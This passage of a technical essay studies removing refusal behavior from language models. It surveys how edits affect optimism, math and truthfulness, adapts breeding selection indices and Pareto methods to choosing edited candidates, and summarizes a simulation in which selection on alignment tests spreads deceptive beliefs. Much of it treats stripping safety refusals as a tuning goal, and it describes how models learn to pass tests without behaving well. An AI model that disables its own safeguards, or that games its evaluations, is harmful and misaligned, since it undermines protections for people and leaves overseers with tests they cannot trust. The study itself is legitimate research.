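| Words of concession such as "although", per 100 | +1.39 | +1.00 |

Both edited models were more optimistic than their originals. The rising market can't explain the difference, because each edited model was given the same material as its original. The gap also appeared in weeks when the market fell, at 9.0 points for Gemma and 10.3 for Qwen. The added optimism did not come with greater skill. The edited Gemma model's choices gained more than the original's in rising weeks and lost more in falling ones.

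Gemma's and Qwen's confidence moved in opposite directions. Gemma's average barely changed, but the share of its predictions with a confidence of 0.60 or less rose from 16% to 30%. Qwen became clearly more confident, and its calibration probably worsened, since its predictions remained about as good as coin flips. Someone who had tested only Qwen might have concluded that removing refusal makes models more confident.

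A model's stated confidence also didn't match how consistent its predictions were. In all four models, the five attempts at a prediction agreed 91–95% of the time. The edited Gemma model reported less confidence, but its predictions didn't vary more.

#### Two faults in the test setup

An earlier pilot had pointed to a different conclusion, as the edited model no longer gave low-confidence answers. But the original and edited models had been quantized with different tools. Quantization stores weights with fewer digits to save memory. The pilot's predictions also disagreed across five attempts in 45% of cases, compared with 5–9% in the main study. With unquantized weights, the edited Gemma model gave more low-confidence answers than the original.

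A second fault appeared in the main study, where the edited Gemma model came with an outdated chat template that put brackets and stray line-break codes into the system prompt. Fafuła found this by checking the exact text each model received against the logged number of tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads. He discarded that model's predictions and collected them again with the original model's template. For Qwen, the token counts matched in all 1,080 combinations of company and week.

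#### Departures from the plan

Fafuła registered three predictions before collecting data, and only the first, that edited models would be more optimistic, held up as planned. The second was that edited models would give fewer answers with a confidence of 0.45 or less. No model gave such answers more than 0.2% of the time, so Fafuła raised the limit to 0.60 after seeing the data. With the new limit, the edited Gemma gave more low-confidence answers, contrary to the prediction.

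The third prediction was that edited models would express less doubt. Fafuła planned to choose the list of doubt words in advance but chose it only afterward, and the choice affects the result. If words of concession count as doubt, the edited Gemma model expresses slightly more doubt than its original (0.43 words per 100), while the edited Qwen model still expresses less.

Two other changes from the plan matter less. Fafuła planned to add 40 medium-sized companies only if the first 20 showed an effect. He based the decision to add them on data from the faulty Gemma run, but the corrected data also met the condition. He also analyzed individual predictions instead of one consensus for each company and week, but grouping them by week kept the intervals conservative.

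#### What could still explain the optimism

The evidence against general damage is indirect. Every model always produced valid output, and Qwen followed the required format just as well after the edit. Gemma's answers became slightly less specific about what would change its prediction, giving a concrete price or level 85% of the time instead of 95%. But the study didn't include a randomly edited model, which might also have shifted toward a default answer, such as predicting a rise.

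Fafuła argues that the opposite changes in confidence must come from differences between the original models, because the same publisher edited both. However, the publisher's exact procedure isn't public, so it may have varied between models. The study also covered only one task, in Polish.

Fafuła leaves open the possibility that the optimism is part of a more general cheerfulness. If it is, removing refusal could strengthen forced positivity, so someone who wants a model to write darker stories would have reason to test for both.

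### Mathematics losses depend on the method and the test

Mathematics is a sensitive test for damage because one wrong step can make the answer wrong. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) measured GSM8K scores before and after removing refusal from each of three models with three methods. The table lists the changes for each model from lowest to highest, so the columns don't correspond to methods.

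| Model | Original score | Lowest change | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 44.6% | −4.5 | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 48.5% | −0.9 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 70.9% | −18.8 | −0.4 | +1.5 |

Each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points. If the errors are independent, the difference between two scores has a standard error of 1.3 × √2, or about 1.8 points. Seven of the nine changes are smaller than this and could easily be due to chance.

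The 18.8-point fall is far too large for that. Young suggests that refusal and mathematical reasoning may overlap inside the model. But another method slightly raised the same model's score, so removing refusal doesn't have to harm its mathematics. The methods may have removed different amounts of refusal, and Young reports remaining refusals for only one of them. Each result also comes from a single run.

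Models that reason at length before answering raise another problem, because some of their answers never finish. Abliterlitics' *Gemma 4 12B Unified* compares twelve edited versions of one such model from Google. When unfinished answers counted as wrong, the changes in GSM8K scores ranged from −28.8 to +1.4 points. When only finished answers counted, they ranged from −2.7 to +1.9.

One version left 24.0% of its answers unfinished, compared with 7.6% for the original. Multiplying the share of finished answers by the accuracy of those answers gives the overall scores:

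Original: 0.924 × 88.7% ≈ 82.0%

Edited: 0.760 × 88.0% ≈ 66.9%

Nearly all of the 15-point loss came from answers that the edited model failed to finish. This still harms anyone who needs an answer, but it differs from losing the ability to do mathematics. Accuracy on finished answers could overstate the edited model's ability if it failed to finish the hardest problems. Comparing the two models only on problems that both finished would avoid this.

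The test settings affected even the original model's results. In an early run, the tester included five worked examples and a phrase that told the software when to stop. The examples sent the model into loops and the stop phrase cut off its reasoning, so 92% of the responses came back empty. Removing both fixed the problem.

### A correlation across twelve versions

The Gemma comparison also provides data for calculating a trait correlation between refusal and truthfulness. The tester gave each version 400 harmful requests and had a judge model read every reply. The versions complied with 23.8% to 89.8% of the requests, compared with 21.0% for the original. All twelve versions scored lower than the original on TruthfulQA, by 1.6 to 17.2 points.

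Versions that complied more tended to lose more truthfulness, with a correlation of 0.38. A positive correlation is what we would expect if the two were linked, but with only twelve versions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.24 to 0.79. Leaving out one version gives a correlation between 0.24 and 0.59, depending on which version is left out.

KL divergence on 100 harmless prompts correlates much more strongly with the fall in TruthfulQA, at 0.90 (interval about 0.68 to 0.97). The correlation is still 0.72 without the two versions that changed most. Versions that changed more on prompts unrelated to refusal tended to lose more truthfulness, which suggests that general damage caused much of the difference between versions.

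Damage doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. Four versions scored within 0.2 points of the original on MMLU-Pro, the test of knowledge and reasoning, but lost 1.6 to 4.2 points on TruthfulQA. Adjusting for KL divergence raises the correlation between compliance and truthfulness loss from 0.38 to 0.70, while adjusting for its logarithm instead lowers the correlation to 0.29. Both adjustments are reasonable, so twelve versions are too few to show how strong the remaining link is.

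People also chose which of these versions to publish, and probably discarded others that still refused or had lost too much ability. This filtering can change a correlation measured across the published versions.

Measurement errors could have distorted the results further. For one version, harmful compliance was 76.5% by a keyword test but 89.8% by the judge model. For another, the keyword test's result was 8 points too high.

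Rounding had nearly erased two of the edits in the published files. The files stored weights in steps of about 0.8% of their size, but these edits changed the weights by less than 0.1% on average. A weight that should have changed from 1 to 1.0005 would be rounded back to 1. The tester therefore applied both edits separately, at higher precision. Otherwise, the two versions would have seemed almost free of side effects because they contained almost none of the edit.

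### Why correlations differ between sets of candidates

A correlation from one set of candidates may not hold in another. Across eight different models that Young edited with the same method, those with higher KL divergence also kept more of their refusals, with a correlation of 0.87. If the same pattern held across the twelve Gemma versions, which are one model edited in many ways, those with higher KL divergence would have complied less with harmful requests, but the correlation between KL divergence and harmful compliance is only 0.09. Young also counted refusals by keywords, which may explain part of the difference.

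Genetic correlations vary between populations for a similar reason. Suppose one gene raises both milk yield and fertility, while another raises milk yield but lowers fertility. The correlation between the two traits is positive in a herd where only the first gene varies between cows and negative in a herd where only the second does, even though the genes work the same way in both herds.

Components inside a model could act like these genes. Suppose component A moves refusal and truthfulness in the same direction, and component B moves them in opposite directions by equal amounts. If A and B vary independently across the candidates, with variances V(A) and V(B), the trait correlation is

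r = (V(A) − V(B)) / (V(A) + V(B))

If one way of making candidates gives A nine times the variance of B, the correlation is 0.8, and it becomes −0.8 if another way reverses that ratio. Such a difference between methods could explain why removing refusal tends to lower truthfulness, while pushing a model toward truthfulness can weaken refusal.

Random errors in two tests make the measured correlation weaker than the true one. The measured correlation is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the tests' reliabilities. If the tests have reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, a true correlation of 0.6 would appear as 0.6 × √(0.8 × 0.5), or about 0.38. Two teams testing the same candidate models could therefore find different correlations simply because one used a longer, more reliable test.

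Damage also varies between models, even when the edit is the same. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) removed a direction that makes a model's earlier answers influence its later ones. This almost eliminated the influence in all 19 models tested. Perplexity rose by at most 9% in 14 of them, but in Gemma 2 27B it rose to 15 times its original level, and the model lost 23 points on the MMLU knowledge test. The rise in perplexity came from the first token of the text, to which many models direct much of their attention.

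A searcher can check whether a link holds in another family by making a batch of candidates from each family and calculating the correlation within each batch. Combining the batches first could mislead, because one family may refuse less and be more truthful than the other. The batches also need to be fairly large. With 50 independent candidates in each, a difference between correlations of 0.5 and 0.3 could easily arise by chance, but a difference between 0.5 and −0.2 almost certainly would not.

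## Choosing a model while holding other behaviors steady

If the candidate models that refuse least are also less truthful, someone choosing a model can pick one that refuses somewhat more but is more truthful. Animal breeders make similar trade-offs by combining several traits into one score, called a selection index, and choosing the animals that score best.

### Selection indices

H. F. Smith described the method for plants in 1936, and L. N. Hazel gave it its name in 1943. An index is a weighted sum of an individual's measured traits:

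I = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

The breeder first decides how much a one-unit change in each trait is worth. If w lists these values, the best weights are

b = P⁻¹Gw

G is the table of real variances and covariances from Lande's equation. P is the same table for the measured scores, which include noise, and P⁻¹ is its inverse. If the tests had no noise, P would equal G and the weights would equal the values. Noise generally shifts weight away from the less reliable tests.

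Suppose a searcher thinks one point of truthfulness is worth three points of refusal. As before, measured refusal has a standard deviation of 10 points and a reliability of 0.8, real truthfulness has a standard deviation of 3, and the trait correlation is 0.5. If the truthfulness test has a reliability of 0.5, the formula gives weights of −0.55 for refusal and 1.17 for truthfulness, so a point of measured truthfulness counts about twice as much as a point of refusal instead of three times as much.

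| Choice among 200 candidates | Real change in refusal | Real change in truthfulness | Total value, in refusal points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest refusal score | −22.0 | −3.7 | 11 |
| Best index score | −12.8 | +1.4 | 17 |

Breeders can also set a minimum for each trait, or improve one trait for several generations and then turn to the next. *The statistical theory of linear selection indices from phenotypic to genomic selection* (Cerón‐Rojas and Crossa, 2022) reports that a selection index achieved more than either alternative in several comparisons. This result depends on assumptions such as normally distributed traits.

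A searcher with few candidates can't estimate P and G well. The base index is a simpler option that uses the values in w directly as weights. *Optimum breeding strategies using genomic and phenotypic selection* (Marulanda, Mi and colleagues, 2021) found that the base index did almost as well as the Smith–Hazel index in calculations for wheat breeding, and recommends it for practical use.

### The restricted index

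Many searchers would struggle to say how many points of refusal one point of truthfulness is worth, but they might find it easier to require that truthfulness not fall. *Evaluation criterion for response to selection with constraint* credits Kempthorne and Nordskog (1959) with adding such restrictions to the index. Their restricted index maximizes the gain in one trait while keeping the expected change in others at zero.

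To do this, the index must have zero covariance with each protected trait. With two behaviors and no noise, it is

I = refusal − (rσ₁/σ₂) × truthfulness

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of refusal and truthfulness, and the searcher picks the candidate with the lowest I. With standard deviations of 10 and 3 and a correlation of 0.5, the factor in brackets is 1.67. Suppose one candidate refuses 30% of prompts and scores 56 on truthfulness, while another refuses 28% and scores 53. Among these candidates, a truthfulness score 3 points lower typically comes with 5 points less refusal. The second candidate refuses only 2 points less, so the index favors the first.

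The index varies less than refusal does, because it leaves out the variation that truthfulness accounts for. Its standard deviation is σ₁√(1 − r²), so the best candidate's expected fall in refusal is

i · σ₁ · √(1 − r²)

For the best of 200 candidates, the selection intensity i is 2.75. If refusal is measured without noise and has a standard deviation of 10 points, choosing on refusal alone lowers it by 27.5 points. If refusal and truthfulness have a correlation of 0.5, holding truthfulness steady reduces the drop to 2.75 × 10 × √0.75, or 23.8 points.

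| Trait correlation | Fall in refusal, truthfulness ignored | Fall in truthfulness | Fall in refusal, truthfulness held steady |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 27.5 | 1.7 | 26.9 |
| 0.5 | 27.5 | 4.1 | 23.8 |
| 0.8 | 27.5 | 6.6 | 16.5 |
| 0.9 | 27.5 | 7.4 | 12.0 |

The stronger the correlation, the more of the fall in refusal the searcher has to give up to protect truthfulness. At a correlation of 0.5, the searcher gives up 3.7 points of the fall to avoid losing 4.1 points of truthfulness. At 0.9, the searcher gives up more than half of the fall for the same protection.

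Protecting several behaviors can limit the reduction in refusal as much as protecting one closely linked behavior. With several protected behaviors, r² in the formula becomes the share of the variation in refusal that they together account for. Four behaviors that are uncorrelated with each other but each correlate 0.45 with refusal account for 4 × 0.45² = 0.81 of that variation, as much as a single behavior with a correlation of 0.9.

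Protecting truthfulness gives up more of the fall in refusal when the measurements are noisy. With the reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5 from the first example, it shrinks that fall from 22.0 points to 16.5, a loss of 25% instead of 13%. The index holds truthfulness at the level of the average candidate, so if merging or editing has already made that candidate less truthful than the original model, the index won't restore what was lost.

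Marulanda and colleagues calculated gains for wheat rather than measuring them in harvests, and their results agree closely with the square-root rule. Grain yield and protein content had a genetic correlation of −0.40. In their faster breeding scheme, selecting for yield alone would raise yield by 1.05 units a year. With protein held steady, the rule predicts a gain of 0.96, and their more detailed calculation gave 0.95. Setting separate minimums for the two traits gave 0.88.

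Over many generations, a trait can drift even when breeders try to keep it stable. *Combining genomic prediction and multi-trait indices through stochastic simulations* simulated 30 years of crop breeding in which one aim was to limit changes in plant height. Average height ended near 6.0 with the Smith–Hazel index and 4.2 with the Pesek–Baker index, which lets breeders specify the gain they want in each trait. A model's other behaviors could drift in the same way over many rounds of a merge search, especially if the searcher keeps using correlations from the first batch.

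### Behaviors outside the index

A restricted index protects only the behaviors included in it. Cerón‐Rojas and Crossa warn in their 2018 textbook chapter *The Linear Phenotypic Selection Index Theory* that predictions for several traits are valid only if breeders measure every correlated trait that affects selection and include it in the analysis.

Protecting one behavior can even make the loss in another worse. Call refusal x, truthfulness y and the ability to recognize harm z. If the searcher picks the candidate that refuses least while holding truthfulness steady, the expected fall in harm recognition is

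i · σ(z) · (r(xz) − r(xy)r(yz)) / √(1 − r(xy)²)

Suppose harm recognition has a standard deviation of 3 points, refusal correlates 0.5 with both truthfulness and harm recognition, and those two are uncorrelated with each other. If the searcher ignores truthfulness, harm recognition falls by 2.75 × 3 × 0.5 = 4.1 points. If the searcher holds truthfulness steady, harm recognition falls by 4.8 points, because the index now relies more on differences in refusal that are unrelated to truthfulness, including those linked to harm recognition.

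If truthfulness and harm recognition also have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, holding truthfulness steady reduces the fall in harm recognition to 2.4 points. The searcher can't know which case applies without measuring harm recognition.

### Pareto selection

Pareto selection avoids having to weight the measures before the search. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The search discards dominated candidates and keeps the rest, called the Pareto front.

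| Candidate | Refusal | Truthfulness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 50 | Kept |
| B | 10% | 52 | Kept |
| C | 20% | 60 | Kept |
| D | 12% | 51 | Discarded, because B is better on both |

This approach can keep useful candidates that a weighted sum would never choose. B beats A on a weighted sum only if a point of truthfulness is worth more than 2.5 points of refusal, and beats C only if it is worth less than 1.25. These conditions can't both hold, so no weights select B. Yet B would be the best choice for someone who wants the least refusal with a truthfulness score of at least 52.

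Pareto selection becomes less helpful as the number of measures grows. If ten measures are unrelated, one candidate has a 1 in 1,024 chance of beating another on all ten. Most of a batch of 200 candidates would then be on the Pareto front, and the searcher would still have to choose among them.

In *EvoPref*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) used Pareto selection to evolve adapters for Mistral 7B. They scored 32 adapters per generation on helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty for 50 generations, and kept an archive of good adapters with different strengths. They measured honesty as accuracy on 100 TruthfulQA questions.

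The archives provide rare evidence of how traits correlate across many candidates. Helpfulness had a correlation of −0.67 with harmlessness and −0.31 with honesty, while harmlessness and honesty had a correlation of 0.18. If the last figure applied to a search for less refusal, holding honesty steady would shrink the drop in refusal by less than 2%. But harmlessness here means that a safety classifier approved the answers, not that the model refused. Pareto selection also removes candidates that are poor on every measure, which tends to make the remaining correlations more negative than in an unselected batch.

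The adapter that Guo and colleagues found put most emphasis on safety gave safe answers to 93.8% of adversarial prompts, compared with 91.2% for their standard choice. Its TruthfulQA score was also higher (54.9 versus 53.3), but its score on a general test of preferred answers was lower (74.8 versus 75.5). The full TruthfulQA test included the 100 questions used in the search, so some of the gain in truthfulness may come from repeated selection on those questions. Guo and colleagues caution that their automated scores are imperfect measures of good behavior, and that larger models would need more efficient ways to evaluate candidates.

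### What KL divergence can miss

People who remove refusal often search for an edit that gives few refusals and a low KL divergence from the original model on harmless prompts. They use KL divergence as a proxy for every other behavior. It takes little work to measure because nobody has to grade the answers, and it helps detect general damage, as the twelve edited Gemma versions showed. But the model for the Swiss court scored lower on TruthfulQA even though its makers had used such a search.

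One reason is that a small change in probability can reverse an answer when two answers are almost equally likely. Suppose the original model gives a true answer a probability of 0.52 and a false one 0.48, and an edit swaps these figures. A model that always picks the likelier answer now gets the question wrong, but the KL divergence is only

0.52 × ln(0.52/0.48) + 0.48 × ln(0.48/0.52) ≈ 0.003

Now suppose another edit changes only how the model opens a reply. The original begins with "Sure" 70% of the time and "Certainly" 30% of the time, and the edited model uses each half the time. The divergence is

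0.7 × ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.5) ≈ 0.082

This harmless change in wording scores about 26 times as high as the change from a true answer to a false one.

Averaging over many prompts makes the difference larger. Suppose that on 100 prompts, one candidate gets five close questions wrong but otherwise matches the original, while another changes only its opening words on all 100.

| Candidate | Correct answers lost | Average KL divergence |
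|---|---|---|
| Reverses five close questions | 5 | 0.00016 |
| Changes every opening word | 0 | 0.082 |

A search that minimizes KL divergence would rank the first candidate far higher. If the prompt set contained none of the five questions, the first candidate would seem identical to the original.

Choosing prompts that test the behavior to be preserved can reduce this problem. To protect truthfulness, for example, a searcher can measure KL divergence on questions about misconceptions and count how often the most likely answer changes. It also helps to look at the prompts with the largest divergence, because an average can hide a large shift on a few prompts. These checks don't show whether an answer got better or worse, so someone still has to grade the answers.

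### Searches and training methods that protect safety

#### Evolving the mix of specialists

Kong, Staab and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Soups*, treated safety as one of several goals in a search. They trained a separate adapter of Llama 2 7B for each goal, such as helpfulness or avoiding harm. A small network then set each adapter's share at every layer, depending on the prompt. The search evolved 20 of these networks for two goals and 40 for three. In each generation, it discarded dominated networks and favored those that extended the Pareto front the most.

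On a test that balanced helpfulness against safety, the method averaged 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1, the best result among the adjustable methods compared. Using the same shares in every layer did much worse, which is consistent with the earlier evidence for layer-wise merging.

The finished front includes both safe and unsafe models. When Kong and colleagues asked how to hack a computer network, the model chosen purely for helpfulness gave practical advice, while the model chosen for balance refused and suggested legitimate security resources. Anyone choosing from the front therefore still has to set a minimum level of safety.

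Kong and colleagues say that their method can't create abilities that all the adapters lack, and that adding goals would require a larger population. Scoring the generated text takes most of the computation. The reward models that guided the search were also used to grade the results, so the networks may have learned to score well on those models in particular, though a separate judge model largely agreed with the scores on the helpfulness and safety test. The method's guarantees don't cover adversarial prompts or prompts unlike those in the search.

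#### Anchoring a circuit

Liu, Fu and Ho (2026), in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, tried to preserve refusal while models trained on problems they had generated themselves. They first broke the models' internal activity into features and estimated how much each feature contributed to refusals. The features that mattered across three collections of harmful prompts formed what they call a safety circuit, less than 2% of the total. During training, they subtracted a penalty from the usual objective:

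objective = task reward − λ × change in the safety circuit

Without the penalty, 500 steps of one training method lowered refusals of harmful requests from 99.0% to 69.9% in Qwen3 4B, from 98.7% to 75.4% in Gemma 2 2B, and from 96.2% to 72.1% in a small Llama model. With the penalty, all three stayed above 95%. Liu and colleagues also tested a larger model and a longer training run:

| Model | Training steps | Refusals, no penalty | Refusals, with penalty | Task score, no penalty | Task score, with penalty |
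|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 500 | 69.9% | 98.5% | 64.7 | 64.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5,000 | 61.2% | 95.8% | 45.8 | 45.4 |

Making the model safer barely reduced its problem-solving ability in these runs, which suggests that refusal and problem-solving were only weakly linked. But too large a penalty slightly reduced ability and made the model refuse more harmless requests. At λ = 0.8, the setting Liu and colleagues recommend, the model refused up to 18% of harmless requests. Elsewhere they give λ as 0.1 for the main experiments, so it isn't clear which setting produced the results.

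The circuit also doesn't account for all refusals. Switching it off in the Llama model reduced refusals from 96.2% to 48.7%. Liu and colleagues prove that a small change to the circuit can change refusal only a little, but they note that this depends on the circuit being responsible for refusal.

The method requires gradient-based training, so it doesn't transfer directly to a search among merges. A searcher could measure how far each candidate's circuit has moved and use that as another score. Someone trying to remove refusal would need to anchor a different circuit, such as one for truthfulness or recognizing harm, and Liu and colleagues didn't look for such circuits.

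#### Selective generalization

Selective generalization means training a model so that a useful skill spreads to new situations while an unwanted habit doesn't. An informal study compared seven methods for this in two experiments. In one, researchers trained Qwen3 8B to give bad medical advice and used about 300 examples of good behavior to try to keep it well behaved on other subjects.

In one experiment, researchers taught a small Gemma model to find greatest common divisors. Whenever a user in the training data suggested an answer, the answer was right. The model became better at mathematics but also learned to agree with users who were wrong, even about capital cities and medicine. To prevent this, the researchers added examples in which the assistant corrected users about capital cities.

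Mixing the good examples into the training data wasn't enough to prevent the bad habit from spreading, because the model learned those examples without applying them widely. Giving them much more weight prevented the spread but hurt the skill. Penalizing KL divergence from the original model on the good examples gave a better trade-off than the more elaborate methods. This supports measuring KL divergence on prompts close to the behavior someone wants to protect.

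Every method involved a trade-off between skill and good behavior. The protection was also narrow, since only examples about greatest common divisors stopped the model from agreeing with wrong answers on that subject. The researchers add that anyone inspecting their training data could have predicted the bad habits, so subtler data might be harder to handle. Results in the mathematics experiment varied widely between runs.

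Another approach adds a prompt during training that explicitly asks for the unwanted trait, then leaves the prompt out when people use the model. The model can then learn one of two linked traits while suppressing the other. However, the experiments on the piggyback hypothesis showed that the bad behavior may return when a prompt contains cues from training. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) proposes using an adapter instead of the prompt and removing it before release, so no prompt remains to act as a trigger.

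### A simulation of selection by tests

Every method so far relies on tests, and repeated selection can favor models that pass the tests without behaving better. Eicher (2026) explored this in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, using simulated populations rather than real language models. Each simulated model was a collection of beliefs, and each belief had one number for its effect on an alignment test and another for its true value to the world. Models with higher test scores were more likely to produce copies of themselves.

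Eicher called a belief deceptive if it raised the test score but had negative true value. If ρ is the correlation between the two numbers, the share of such beliefs at the start is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π

This share is 25% when the test is unrelated to true value, about 10% when ρ is 0.8, and zero when ρ is 1. With an unrelated test, selection raised the share from 25% to 34.7%, and the final models had an average true value of −0.028. With a perfect test, no deceptive beliefs remained and average true value rose to 0.398. The final test scores were almost the same in both cases, so they could not be used alone to tell which population was better.

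In a second version, beliefs came from three groups: beneficial, neutral and deceptive. When 10% came from the deceptive group at the start, 31.8% of the final models' beliefs were deceptive. Part of the difference comes from how beliefs were counted, because those from the other groups also counted as deceptive if their value happened to be negative.

Random mutations in the beliefs helped selection raise test scores. Under strong selection, the average score reached 0.96 with mutations and 0.70 without them. But in the runs with mutations, true value fell slightly, from −0.058 to −0.083, as selection became stronger.

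Eicher then tried to improve the tests. When evaluators gradually became better at detecting true value, the share of deceptive beliefs fell by 4.4 percentage points compared with an unchanging test. Test scores fell by 0.101 and true value rose by 0.048, though this rise was not quite statistically significant. Changing the questions to target common deceptive beliefs did not help by itself, and true value fell by 0.060.

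Combining better evaluators, changing tests, and mutations worked best. True value rose by 0.122, and the share of deceptive beliefs fell by 8.7 points. Test scores did not change significantly (−0.006), although Eicher's conclusion lists them among the improvements. The study did not test the measures in pairs, so changing tests may have added little to the other two.

The simulated beliefs were simple, independent and additive, whereas behaviors in a language model share components, so the numbers can't be used to predict the outcome of a merge search. The simulation does illustrate why new questions may not be enough. For example, new prompts would not fix a refusal test that only looks for certain phrases, but a judge that reads the whole answer would raise the correlation between the score and what the searcher wants to know.

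### A test plan

Before creating candidate models, the searcher should write down which behaviors to test, how to score them and how much loss is acceptable. A reasonable panel would cover harmful compliance, refusal of harmless requests, truthfulness, calibration, harm recognition, optimism in forecasts, general knowledge and following instructions, plus forced positivity if that is the behavior being reduced. Deciding in advance matters because later choices can change the result, as the list of doubt words did in the study of stock predictions.

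Running eight tests also makes a false alarm more likely. If each test has a 5% chance of showing a loss that isn't real, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. Requiring stronger evidence from each test, so that its chance of a false alarm is one-eighth of 5%, brings the overall chance back to about 5%.

The winner then needs a retest with fresh prompts on every behavior used to select it. In the first index example, the winner would measure 6.1 points more truthful than the average candidate, but only 1.4 of those points would be real. If fresh prompts aren't available, the formulas can estimate how much of the lead is luck, but they depend on assumptions that a retest doesn't need.

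Kong and colleagues changed the prompts between rounds, which also helps. If a weak candidate has a 30% chance of surviving a round by luck, its chance of surviving five rounds with independent prompts is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. With the same prompts in every round, the same lucky answers could help it each time.

Anyone choosing a model should test truthfulness with both multiple-choice and free-form questions, since the two gave different results for Gemma 2 9B after refusal removal. Free-form grading should record declined and unfinished answers separately. Some prompts should also resemble the parent models' training data, in case an unwanted behavior appears only with such prompts.

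Testing all this on every candidate would be expensive, but the searcher can do it in stages:

| Stage | Models | Behaviors | Prompts per behavior | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 200 candidates | 2 (refusal and truthfulness) | 100 | 40,000 |
| Finalists | 10 best and 10 random candidates | 8 | 200 | 32,000 |
| Final check | Winner and original model | 8 | 400 | 6,400 |

The random candidates are the unselected comparison group. The final check needs prompts that were not used to choose the model, because choosing among the finalists, like the earlier selection, favors candidates that scored well by luck.

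The three stages need 78,400 replies in total, about a quarter of the 320,000 needed to test every candidate on the full panel with 200 prompts per behavior. A search on refusal alone, with 100 prompts per candidate, would need 20,000. At ten replies a second, the three stages would take a little over two hours and the refusal search about half an hour, plus grading time. The three stages would also use up good test questions. TruthfulQA has about 800, enough for the three stages but not for a second search with fresh questions.

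Even then, small losses would be hard to confirm. Suppose the selected model gets 7% of the final questions wrong that the original got right, and gets 3% right that the original got wrong. Comparing the models question by question gives a loss of 4 points with a standard error of about 1.6. That loss would be statistically significant in a single test, but it falls just short of the stricter threshold for eight tests.

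The value of the extra work depends on how people will use the model. A hobbyist who wants darker stories might accept a 4-point loss in truthfulness, while a court relying on the model's summaries might not. The plan also can't help much if every candidate has the same problem. If refusal and truthfulness correlate at 0.9 in the first batch, the searcher would probably gain more by trying different parents or another way of removing refusal than by testing the same candidates more thoroughly.
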